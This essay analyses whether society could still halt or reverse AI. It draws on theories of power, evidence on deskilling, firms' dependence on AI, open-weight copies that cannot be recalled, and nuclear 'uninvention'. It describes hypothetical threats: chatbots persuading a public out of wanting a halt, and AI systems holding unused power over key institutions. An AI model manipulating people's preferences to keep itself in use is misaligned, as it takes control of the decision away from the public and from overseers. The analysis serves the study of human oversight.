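A society may follow small changes of preference but not large ones because it has a fixed limit, like the floor of 45 in society A. However many people want zero, and however strongly, they get 45, and more votes or money can't lower it within the time allowed. Perhaps nobody is left who can do the work by hand, and there isn't enough time to train new people.

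When moving between two stable conditions is possible but difficult, a society can appear able to follow only small changes of preference. A ball in a wide, flat-bottomed dish with another dish beside it behaves similarly. If someone tilts the table slightly, the ball rolls in that direction but doesn't climb the rim. A hard enough push sends it into the other dish, where it stays after the pushing stops. A society with a great deal of AI and a society with very little might both be stable in this way, because schools in the first would teach people to supervise AI systems, schools in the second would teach them to do the work themselves, and each arrangement would sustain itself. People in the first society could still reduce AI to zero if they were willing to live through some bad years after the AI was gone and before the skills had come back.

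Measurements taken near a system's resting point don't show how large a push it would take to move the system into a different condition. Lundström (2017), in *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures*, draws three identical balls at rest on stands that have the same shape near the ball but different shapes further out. The three are equally stable by any local measure, although a much smaller push would knock one ball off its stand than another. He proposes measuring the smallest push that sends a system into a different condition, in one version by the energy it takes. For AI, the counterpart would be the least people would have to give up to move society into a different condition.

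A system's resistance to small pushes can fall while its resistance to large ones rises. *Local versus global stability in dynamical systems with consecutive Hopf-Bifurcations* (2023) describes a class of systems that withstand large pushes best at the point where they lose their stability against small ones. By analogy, a society could become easier to nudge but harder to move out of its current state. The equations only suggest this possibility, and they deal with single shocks, whereas a population can keep pushing for years.

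Sometimes the only obstacle to a large change is that people have no way to ask for it. For example, a school might let parents choose each year among three AI tutoring programs, on a form with no option for "none." The school follows the parents' choices and would look very responsive in a survey. It could also drop all three programs tomorrow, but parents can't ask for that on the form. This is the easiest of these obstacles to remove, since it only takes an extra line on the form, though the people who design the form may have reasons not to add one.

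*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) includes this problem in a model built on decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. In the model, people can lose influence because fewer of them take part in decisions, because AI systems gain decision-making power of their own, or because AI systems shape which alternatives reach the human decision-makers (agenda control). In the last case, people could keep every vote they have and never get to vote on stopping AI. A channel for influencing decisions that nobody understands is not much better than a missing one. The forum post on measuring disempowerment illustrates this with an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without telling them what the buttons do.

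*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models someone who takes advice from an AI system, and measures how much of what she originally wanted she can still secure by her own choices. Under the paper's assumptions, she can secure less as the adviser's influence grows, which leaves her with "goals intact and hands tied". The paper sets aside the case in which the relationship changes what she wants. In that case, she might still be able to secure as much of what she originally wanted but no longer wish to, and neither a lower floor nor a better form would help.

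### Every society has limits

Large changes are also hard to make outside AI. No modern country could give up electricity within a year, and after farming had multiplied the population, most people couldn't have gone back to hunting and gathering. Many constitutions deliberately make large changes harder than small ones, so that voters can change a tax rate by a point at any election but need far more than a bare majority to abolish the courts. If such limits were enough to make people disempowered, the word would apply to nearly everybody for thousands of years and be of little use.

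This is a good objection to treating every floor as a catastrophe. How much a floor matters depends on which outcomes lie below it. People who can't give up electricity lose little, because hardly anyone has a reason to want to. With AI it is easy to name a reason in advance. If widely used systems turned out to be dangerous, people could come to want far less AI within weeks, and they would be entirely justified. That change wouldn't follow the bell curve that described the quiet years, so people might reach the floor right away, even if they would reach it only once in 740 ordinary years.

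It also matters whether the range is shrinking. A constitution's limits mostly stay where its drafters put them, and citizens can look them up. A minimum level of AI use that rises as people use AI more isn't written down anywhere, and growth in people's other options may hide it. For example, AI might make possible cures and cheap energy that no earlier population could have chosen. People could then have more options than ever, even if they lost the option of withdrawing AI that same year.

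To find out, someone would have to ask the same hospital or ministry every year how far it could cut its use of AI within twelve months, and what the consequences would be. Moon and Boudreaux recommend something similar. They want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and to keep the expertise they would need to do so. In society A, honest answers would put the lowest possible level of AI use at 6% after the first year, 11% after the second and 16% after the third. People would know about the rising floor more than a decade before they were likely to reach it.

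## What it means for an outcome to be unreachable

When a hospital manager says her hospital can't cut its use of AI below 16% within a year, she might mean that nobody knows how to do the work without it, that the hospital would go bankrupt, that the health ministry forbids the cut, or that patients would leave for hospitals that kept AI. These obstacles differ in how long they would last and who could remove them, and some may not make the cut impossible.

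### Power as getting what one might want

Philosophers and political scientists often define power by what would happen if somebody wanted something. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power over them. Dahl measures the difference with two probabilities:

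M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the chance that people do something if the other person acts, and p₂ is the chance if he doesn't. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays. If a polite request leaves the chance at 1%, M is 0. If a threat to fail the student raises it to 99%, M is 0.98.

Each value of M applies to one response and one way of bringing it about. A public could have an M of 0.9 for stricter rules on AI in hiring and an M of 0 for a halt, and averaging the two would hide the difference.

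Dahl's definition covers power over people, but stopping AI requires power over an outcome. In *Toward a theory of social power*, Goldman (1972) proposes, roughly, that people have power over an issue if it would turn out whichever way they wanted. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, puts the test as a question: "If the agent were to favor the outcome, would it obtain?" On this conditional account, a population has the power to halt AI when AI would halt if the population wanted it to.

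A person can help cause something without exercising any power. The political theorist Peter Morriss gives the example of a man who takes out his wallet to give to a beggar and is robbed. Abizadeh argues that a person can also have power without acting, since a mafia boss whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out is more powerful than one who has to give orders.

The political theorists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding would often describe people who get what they want without doing anything as lucky rather than powerful. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, set out Barry's definitions before criticising them. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying increases that probability. If a population gets the AI policy it wants in 95 years out of 100, all 95 could be luck in this sense. For Barry, power depends on how much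 opposition someone could overcome, so Mexico isn't more powerful than Costa Rica just because its interests coincide more often with those of the United States.

Lukes and Haglund object that chance is a poor explanation when a group's interests match the outcome year after year, and that one should look for the arrangement that keeps producing the match. That is fair, but the arrangement doesn't have to be the group's own power. For example, AI companies might give people what they want for decades only because it is profitable.

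People may have the power to stop AI even if they have never used it. Abizadeh discusses a farmer who needs rain and has a rainmaking machine that she will switch on if the day stays dry. It rains, so she leaves it off. She didn't cause the rain, but she would have made it rain if the day had stayed dry. Similarly, a public that is content with AI and watches it closely may be able to halt or reverse it if people became unhappy with it.

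### A veto that nobody has triggered

Frankfurt's *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (1969) discusses situations in which a person couldn't have chosen differently, but whatever ruled out the alternative played no part in the choice. In the usual example, Black wants Jones to make a certain decision and has a device that can detect when Jones is about to decide otherwise and change his mind. Jones makes that decision on his own, and the device does nothing. Frankfurt argued that Jones may be morally responsible even though he couldn't have decided otherwise.

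Suppose a committee has to countersign every law on AI, and would refuse to sign only a halt. Over thirty years the voters ask for a hundred other changes and get all of them. The conditional account correctly implies that they have no power to halt AI, but you couldn't tell this from their record. Someone who began with a 20% suspicion that the committee would veto a halt should still have a 20% suspicion after the hundredth law, because these laws were equally likely to pass whether or not it would.

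The record would be more informative if some of the requests had come close to a halt. If voters had removed AI from the courts, and then from the whole civil service, their success would show that there was no veto strict enough to stop those laws. So the size of the largest change people have obtained is better evidence than the number of small changes.

Some philosophers reply to Frankfurt that Jones keeps a little freedom. As *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains, Black's device needs an early sign that Jones is about to decide differently, and whether to give that sign is still up to Jones. Voters could likewise begin to demand a halt and force the committee to reveal its veto. That wouldn't give them power over AI, but they would know that the committee could block a halt. Forcing the veto into the open would be harder if the committee acted early, for example by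 keeping parties that favour a halt off the ballot for some unrelated reason.

Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, and people can be responsible for an outcome they had no power to prevent. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) agrees with him that responsibility need not require control, but disputes what this implies about determinism. Voters who never wanted a halt might therefore share responsibility for the spread of AI even though they couldn't have stopped it. Butler called the people of 1863 both unable to destroy their machines and content to keep them. In a case like Frankfurt's, both would be true, but they would still have the machines only because they were content to keep them.

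### A wish that fades before it takes effect

The conditional account has more trouble when wanting something takes away the power to get it. Philosophers discovered this problem in definitions of ordinary objects' properties, such as the seemingly obvious one that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break when struck. C. B. Martin refuted this kind of definition with a machine he called an electro-fink. In one setting, it makes a live wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it, so touching the wire produces no current even though it was live until then.

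Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone put it to the test. He points out that the mechanism that removes the disposition doesn't have to act instantly. Electrocution takes a moment, so a fast enough ordinary circuit breaker can interrupt it.

Passing a law takes much longer. Suppose that a majority comes to want a halt and needs two years to elect a sympathetic parliament and pass the law. The demand sets off a campaign of persuasion, partly through the chatbots that people consult every day, and within six months most of them have changed their minds. Nobody vetoes anything. Two statements are then true:

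- If a majority came to want a halt, it would not go on wanting it for two years.
- If a majority came to want a halt and went on wanting it for two years, AI would halt.

Lewis shows that the two statements in a pair like this can both be true, because the second supposes something further from reality than the first. But they support different answers to whether the population can halt AI.

Lewis's example of a protected glass suggests that the country can still halt AI. He imagines a sorcerer who likes a fragile glass and will cast a spell to make it unbreakable if anyone strikes it. Lewis argues that the glass is still fragile because it is physically identical to unprotected glasses from the same production line. By analogy, a country with the same parliament, courts and inspectors as its neighbour would have the same power to halt AI, even if only one of them had the persuaders.

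This seems less convincing for people than for glasses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reports an objection by Randolph Clarke. If something would stop me from doing a thing whenever I tried, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, then it isn't up to me whether I use my capacity to do it. The entry also distinguishes general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who has no racquet and is miles from a court has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability to do it now. The population in the example has only a general ability to halt AI, while the question of whether society could still stop AI is about specific ability.

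Not all persuasion takes power away. If the campaign truthfully tells people that a halt would delay a cancer drug, and they decide they would rather have the drug, AI continues because they want it to. If it works by flooding them with invented scares, they have lost some of their power. In both cases, a pollster might see support for a halt rise to 60% and then fall back to 35%. High responsiveness to lasting wishes is therefore weak evidence of power unless we also know why other wishes didn't last.

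Bales notes that AI systems might influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people prefer and believe. He doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, his term for humanity's loss of influence over civilisation's course, but he thinks it raises similar issues.

People might also never form the wish. The Stanford entry describes an example by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, in which someone has a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to choose to. Similarly, people who had grown up with AI companions might be psychologically unable to want them gone. They would get a rollback if they wanted one, so in that sense it would be within reach, but it would be odd to say that they were in control.

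Wanting an outcome can also create the power to bring it about. A country might have no AI inspectors, no law that permits a halt and no list of its data centres, but a large enough public demand might produce all three. The electro-fink works this way on its other setting, when touching a dead wire makes it live. Judging that country by its existing institutions would underestimate what its people could do.

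But creating the power takes time. Goldman (1974, *Power, time, and cost*) recounts David Braybrooke's complaint that, on Goldman's theory, Richard Nixon already had the power in 1940 to nominate a Chief Justice in 1970. Braybrooke thought that in 1940 Nixon had at most the ability to acquire this power. The disagreement matters less if we give dates. A country that needs four years to train inspectors can't enforce a halt next year, but it may be able to enforce one in five years.

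### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has revived a Roman idea of freedom, which he explained in an interview with Persuasion as not having a boss. A slave with a kind master may do whatever she likes, but only with his permission. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, writes that the Romans considered her unfree however much latitude he gave her. A free person could make a standard range of choices regardless of what anyone else wanted.

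Suppose the owners of the big AI companies are decent people who would switch their systems off if the public asked. On the conditional account, the public has the power to stop AI. Unlike the committee with the secret veto, these owners really would comply. But the public depends on their goodwill, and whoever buys the companies next year might refuse. High responsiveness therefore accurately indicates what people would get now, but it is poor evidence that they would still get it under other owners.

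Dowding, whom Lukes and Haglund quote, defines power as how likely you are to get what you want, if you act, across every possible world that differs from ours only in other people's preferences. The public would be unlikely to get what it wants in the worlds where the owners are stubborn.

Taken literally, though, that test would leave hardly anyone with power. Every law fails when the police, the judges and most other citizens oppose it. Pettit's idea faces a similar objection, since a large enough group of neighbours could always combine against anyone. A more useful test is how many people would have to change their minds before a halt became unreachable. The public's power is fragile if one chief executive's change of mind would be enough, and about as secure as political power gets if the legislature, the courts and the army would all have to change theirs.

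One can also doubt how much this kind of insecurity matters, since a voter might reasonably care more about whether the owners will refuse than about whether they could. Pettit notes that Niko Kolodny has challenged the role that Pettit and like-minded philosophers give non-domination in deciding what the law and the state should do.

Bales defines domination as illegitimate power over people, which may exist even if nobody uses that power. Not all power over others is illegitimate. He gives the example, from the philosopher Amy Allen, of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. If AI systems ran the main military and economic institutions and could ignore human interests, Bales thinks they would plausibly dominate people even if they never used their power. People could be dominated in this way without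 being disenfranchised, because their wishes would still shape civilisation for as long as the AI systems let them.

### When switching off would be suicide

Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995, gave the starkest warning that stopping AI could become too harmful to attempt. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay in Wired. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

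Kaczynski suggests that people will let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions work out better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running may be too complex for people to make. By then people won't be able to just turn the machines off, because they will depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". In this scenario, people don't deliberately give the machines all the power, and the machines don't seize it.

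His conclusion depends on the premise that a ruinous option doesn't count as an option. This premise has much in its favor. Someone who signs a contract at gunpoint could technically have refused, but courts don't enforce the contract. If a country could withdraw AI only by letting a large part of its population starve, it would be pedantic to insist that the country was free to do so.

On the other hand, refusing to make a large sacrifice is itself a choice. If a country could withdraw AI by giving up a tenth of its income, and its voters preferred to keep the income, they have decided the matter and nobody has disempowered them. Saying they "can't" withdraw AI would excuse them from responsibility for that decision. People also sometimes accept terrible harm to themselves, as hunger strikers do, and there is no sharp line between a large sacrifice and a ruinous one.

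The word "suicide" is also ambiguous. If turning off the machines would literally be suicide, people could turn them off but could not survive without them. Almost everyone who wants to be rid of AI wants to be alive afterwards, so the outcome they want would be unreachable. If turning off the machines would only cause a long depression, Kaczynski's conclusion doesn't follow.

For prices short of death, whether an outcome is within reach depends on where one sets the limits on time and sacrifice. Let c(T) be the least that a population would have to give up to get an outcome within T years. The outcome is reachable at price p within T years if

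c(T) ≤ p

Suppose a country uses AI for work that would otherwise take 100,000 trained people, and it has no such people left. It can train 20,000 a year, at $50,000 each. Every unfilled job costs $200,000 a year in lost output. If the government withdraws AI immediately, 100,000 jobs are unfilled in the first year, 80,000 in the second, and so on until the last trainees start work. The country loses less output if it trains people before withdrawing AI.

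| Years of training before withdrawal | Lost output | Training | Total price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $60 billion | $5 billion | $65 billion |
| 1 | $40 billion | $5 billion | $45 billion |
| 2 | $24 billion | $5 billion | $29 billion |
| 3 | $12 billion | $5 billion | $17 billion |
| 4 | $4 billion | $5 billion | $9 billion |
| 5 | nothing | $5 billion | $5 billion |

With a limit of $20 billion, the country can't withdraw within two years but can within three. People who disagree about whether it can go back may therefore both be right if they have different deadlines in mind. These numbers are invented, and how much a real country would lose depends on how much it relies on AI.

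This also separates inability from unwillingness, which Butler conflated. Voters who would give up at most $10 billion are unwilling to withdraw within three years, but if no amount of money could produce the trained people in that time, they are unable to. Their limit may also change. People who would pay $10 billion for a vague feeling of safety might pay $100 billion after a disaster, so anyone who calls a rollback unaffordable should say whose limit they mean.

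What people would lose by pursuing an outcome also sometimes depends on how someone else would respond. A robber decides what will happen to you if you keep your wallet. Abizadeh describes the owner of a giant corporation who would move it abroad if taxes rose, with catastrophic results for the local economy. The owner only wants the lowest taxes and doesn't mean any harm, but the country would lose more by raising taxes because of what he would do. Lukes and Haglund similarly point out that a powerful group can ensure that others would lose a great deal by defeating it. If an AI company could halve the losses from withdrawal by handing over its records, part of those losses is evidence of the company's power.

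The people in Kaczynski's passage may have excellent lives while the machines run, so they are disenfranchised but not what Bales calls incapacitated, meaning unable to build good lives from day to day. To regain their influence over civilisation, they would have to give up food, medicine and perhaps much else. They could reasonably refuse, but they would have no acceptable way out of their disenfranchisement.

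### Able together, unable alone

A group may be able to do something that none of its members can do alone. In one of Abizadeh's examples, three assassins want to push a car over a cliff with their victim inside. None of them is strong enough alone, but any two are. If all three push, the car would still have gone over had any one of them held back. If we measured power by the difference each person made, none of the three would have any, which is absurd. Abizadeh concludes that people can share power without any of them being decisive.

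Unlike the assassins, who all push, people who could stop AI together might never start. Suppose ten translation agencies would all prefer a world without AI translation. Each earns $10,000 a month if all ten give it up, and $6,000 if all ten keep it. An agency that gives it up while any other keeps it loses its clients and earns nothing. If only one agency still uses AI, it earns $8,000, because some clients avoid it.

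Every agency wants the same outcome, and nothing prevents them from reaching it together. But suppose each agency thinks each of the others is 90% likely to give up AI. The chance that all nine others do so is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so giving up AI is worth about $3,900 on average and keeping it about $6,800. An agency would need to be about 97% sure of each of the others before giving up AI was the better bet. If the only agency to keep AI earned $12,000 instead of $8,000, an agency would earn more by keeping AI even if it were certain that all the others would give it up.

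A contract would solve both versions. Each agency would promise to give up AI, but the promise would take effect only once all ten had signed. Signing would then be safe, and an agency that refused would stay at $6,000. So whether the agencies can stop depends partly on whether anyone can write and enforce such a contract, and a competition authority might well forbid it as a cartel.

"If the agencies wanted it, it would happen" is therefore ambiguous. It is true if "wanted" means that they have made a joint decision and can hold one another to it, but it may be false if each of them merely wants the outcome individually. Opinion polls measure individual wants, so a poll showing 90% support for a halt wouldn't show that a halt was reachable.

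Dowding emphasises that groups can fail in this way even when nobody is trying to stop them. Lukes and Haglund reply that somebody powerful often keeps the obstacle in place, deliberately or not. They point to American companies that can punish workers for trying to form a union and face only mild penalties when they break the law. These companies help cause a difficulty in organising that can look internal to the group. The question of who keeps the obstacle in place also applies to AI, where competition between companies and between states makes it much harder for anyone to go first.

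### Four meanings of "cannot"

The hospital manager's inability is physical if nobody could do the work within the year, no matter how much people wanted it or would pay. It is economic if the hospital could do the work by hand, but only for more than the stated limit. It is institutional if she has the staff and the money but no authority, or if no procedure exists for making the decision. It is strategic if every hospital would cut back provided the others did, but none will go first.

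The categories overlap. An obstacle that is physical this year may be economic over ten years, because there is time to train people. A rule that is an institutional obstacle for the manager may not be one for the parliament that wrote it, though the time and effort needed to repeal it should still be counted. Removing one obstacle may also reveal another. If the ministry dropped its rule, the manager might discover that her last experienced radiologist had retired.

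One way to tell these obstacles apart is to ask a hospital manager what she would need to cut her hospital's use of AI to zero by next year. If she asks for money, the obstacle is economic, and the amount she names is an estimate of the price. If she asks for permission, the obstacle is institutional. If she asks for a guarantee that the hospital across town will do the same, it is strategic. If nothing anyone could give her would be enough, it is physical.

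## Dependence on AI and copies that cannot be recalled

People who think AI can no longer be withdrawn mostly point to material obstacles. They argue that workers forget how to do their jobs without AI, or never learn, and that hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on it. They add that copies of trained models are stored on computers that no government has a list of, and that people would still know how to make more. The evidence for these claims varies a lot, and some of the obstacles matter much less for halting AI than for reversing it.

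### Doctors after three months with AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. Because of a trial, the clinics then used the software on some days but not others, so the same doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced.

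Before AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on the days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and put it down partly to over-reliance on the software, according to Fortune (2025).

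Other things besides AI changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, 74% more than in the earlier one. The busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but nobody can check because the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The patients were also different, though the fall was about as large after adjusting for their age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

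The same clinics found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the software switched on, which was still a lower rate than before they had any AI. The doctors may have lost skill and the software made up for half of the loss, or the rate may have fallen anyway because the patients and the workload had changed.

Even if lost skill caused the whole fall, these clinics could work without AI, since they were already doing so much of the time. If they had dropped the software for good that winter, they would have found adenomas in about three fewer patients per hundred than if they had kept it. That could be very bad for those three patients, but it would not have made withdrawal impossible.

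### Whether the skill comes back

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 Norwegian doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in total.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
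| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. A small loss is therefore possible, but one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted figure was 0.69, looks unlikely. The inexperienced doctors are harder to judge because they were still learning, which could hide a loss, and because some of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

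Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone, because the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. This is encouraging, but nobody has followed the same doctors as they lost skill and then regained it. The experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable help from the software, so they had little reason to rely on it and perhaps nothing to recover from.

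In programming, the evidence is mostly about people who are still learning. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI help did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors, especially if they used the AI passively. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those who were also on the rosters of elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of those contests, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was even associated with better results without AI. The likely explanation is that the contests select for people who use AI alongside practice rather than instead of it.

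*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment with logic puzzles that had results similar to the trial with novices. People asked a simulated AI assistant for more help when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Some of that gap may reflect differences between people who ask for help and people who don't. Fortune notes earlier evidence of overreliance on automation in aviation, where pilots have worked with it for decades.

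Doctors who are out of practice can refresh their skills, but a rollback would be much harder if nobody had entered the profession, because there would be no skills to refresh. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, examines the closure of coding schools. The co-founder of one school said that AI's effect on entry-level jobs had made the business unviable. Another, Epicodus, saw enrolment fall by more than 75% in a year but didn't publicly blame AI, and 2U, which ran online courses, went bankrupt mainly because of its debts. The closures are therefore weak evidence about what AI does to a profession, although they reduce the training available whatever their cause.

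AI probably makes some people worse at working without it, especially if they start using it before they have learned the job. The evidence doesn't show that any profession has lost the ability to work without AI.

### Using AI and needing it

Between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Large firms are more likely to use it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI but that these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

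The American figures rose partly because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI use in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the European Union, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. These surveys cover only businesses, so they leave out ministries, courts and armies, where dependence might matter most.

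A firm that uses AI may not depend on it. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, compares a business that needs AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated its customer service. Both count as AI users, but if AI disappeared, the business that automated its customer service could hire people to answer the phone, while the other might have nothing to sell.

Earlier methods often survive for a while. At least 60% of the European firms that used AI in 2025 must have adopted it since 2021, because the share of users was much smaller then. Most of these firms probably still employ people who remember how the work was done before, and many will have kept the old software. Four firms in five don't use AI at all, so an economy can evidently run with many firms doing without it.

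That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a firm can depend on AI that it doesn't use itself. A bakery may truthfully report using no AI, but if its bank relies on AI to catch fraudulent card payments, the bakery will be affected when the bank has to stop using it. A survey that counts bakeries and banks equally is a poor measure of this dependence, because a few banks, telephone networks and electricity companies could matter more than all the other firms together.

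Substitutes for AI are most likely to fail where the volume of work has grown because AI could handle it. A bank that once checked a thousand payments a day by hand can't check ten million that way, even if it rehires all its old clerks. Substitutes also fail where nobody did the work before AI did. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis. Without the model, some could ask an agricultural adviser, but others would have nobody to ask.

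If AI wrote a company's programs and no employee ever learned to read them, the programs will keep running after the AI is gone, but nobody will be able to fix them. Shen and Tamkin found weaknesses in reading code and finding errors, the skills the company would need.

Finally, some people need AI because others have it. A hospital that uses AI to defend its computers could safely stop if attackers stopped using AI too. Whether attackers would have to stop depends on what happens to the copies of AI models that no one controls.

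### Copies that stay where they are

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run it. Some companies keep the weights private and run the model for customers on their own machines, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, limit or cut off their access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. The company cannot do any of this with a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, possibly without the company ever knowing.

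Websites that distribute models can still take them down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere, and nobody can recall every copy. Developers can try to embed hidden marks that help trace models derived from their own. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such marks are harder to maintain once people have the weights, and tracing a copy wouldn't delete it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even researchers struggle to find out how far these models have spread and what people do with them.

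The copies people already have are only months behind the best models on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares published models with the best ones that companies sell access to. On 3 December 2026, the strongest published model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score the best commercial model had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January. For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. The true lag could be longer, because companies may have better models that they haven't released. But if every company shut down its services today, people would still have copies nearly as capable as the best AI on sale last summer.

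Two years ago, a rollback would have left much less capable AI in the copies people kept. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, a published model that caused a stir in January 2025. They think the published models of summer 2026 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. Each release raises the minimum level of AI that a rollback could leave behind. This increase isn't automatic, though. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open models in 2026 and declined to impose one, so at least the next release is still a matter of choice.

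### What governments could still switch off

A copy of a model has no effect until someone runs it, and running the largest models takes a lot of equipment. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per weight, the model fills 1,400 gigabytes of memory. An enthusiast would need 44 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each to hold it, or would have to accept a slower machine. A company serving a million customers would need a data centre, with a building, a power connection and a supplier of chips.

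Much of the use of published models runs through such places anyway. Cloutier and colleagues report that a single hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, twice what OpenAI handled for outside developers at the end of March. Governments know where Fireworks is, and they could order it to stop, cut off its electricity, or ban chip sales to companies like it without having to find any private copies.

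A government could probably withdraw most AI from the economy by closing large services, if the public accepted the loss and data centres abroad closed too. But it couldn't stop a criminal from running AI on a rack of computers in a warehouse, or a farmer from using a small model offline on a phone. Small models are the hardest to withdraw, though there is usually the least reason to withdraw them.

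The remaining copies could still matter. If attackers keep capable models, hospitals and banks have good reason to keep defensive ones, and a government might have to leave those running. A rollback that left AI in a few defensive roles would be incomplete, but most people who want less AI would hardly consider it a failure. A complete rollback is ruled out because weights cannot be recalled, but a large one is not.

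### Could people forget how to build AI?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if nobody designed nuclear weapons for about two generations, anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be written down and kept in textbooks, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle. People can pass on tacit knowledge only by working together, so it dies with those who have it unless they train successors. The paper disputes a long-standing argument that stopping is pointless because people would still know how to build the weapons. Many people think the same about AI, since people would still know how to train models even if a government closed the data centres.

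The history of the atomic bomb gives MacKenzie and Spinardi some good evidence. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought a bomb would be easy to put together once there was enough plutonium. But MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*, which contains a version of the article, that the Los Alamos laboratory was first planned for about 40 scientists and assistants and had a technical staff of around 3,000 within three years. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were excellent and had Stalin's full support, but *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* points out that copying the design took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted in the 1980s and still had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled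 people.

These delays had other causes too. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by the war, and Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. MacKenzie also concedes that a second attempt would be easier now that everybody knows a bomb is possible, that people could learn some of the skills in the nuclear power industry, and that a crude bomb might need much less skill. No nuclear-armed state has stopped its weapons work for as long as two generations, so the central prediction remains untested.

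Training a leading AI model probably also takes a lot of tacit knowledge. Engineers learn from failed attempts how to fix a training run that goes wrong, and they don't write all of it down. If training stopped for decades, some of this knowledge would fade. Making advanced chips may depend even more on practised teams, so a long halt in chipmaking could set AI back further.

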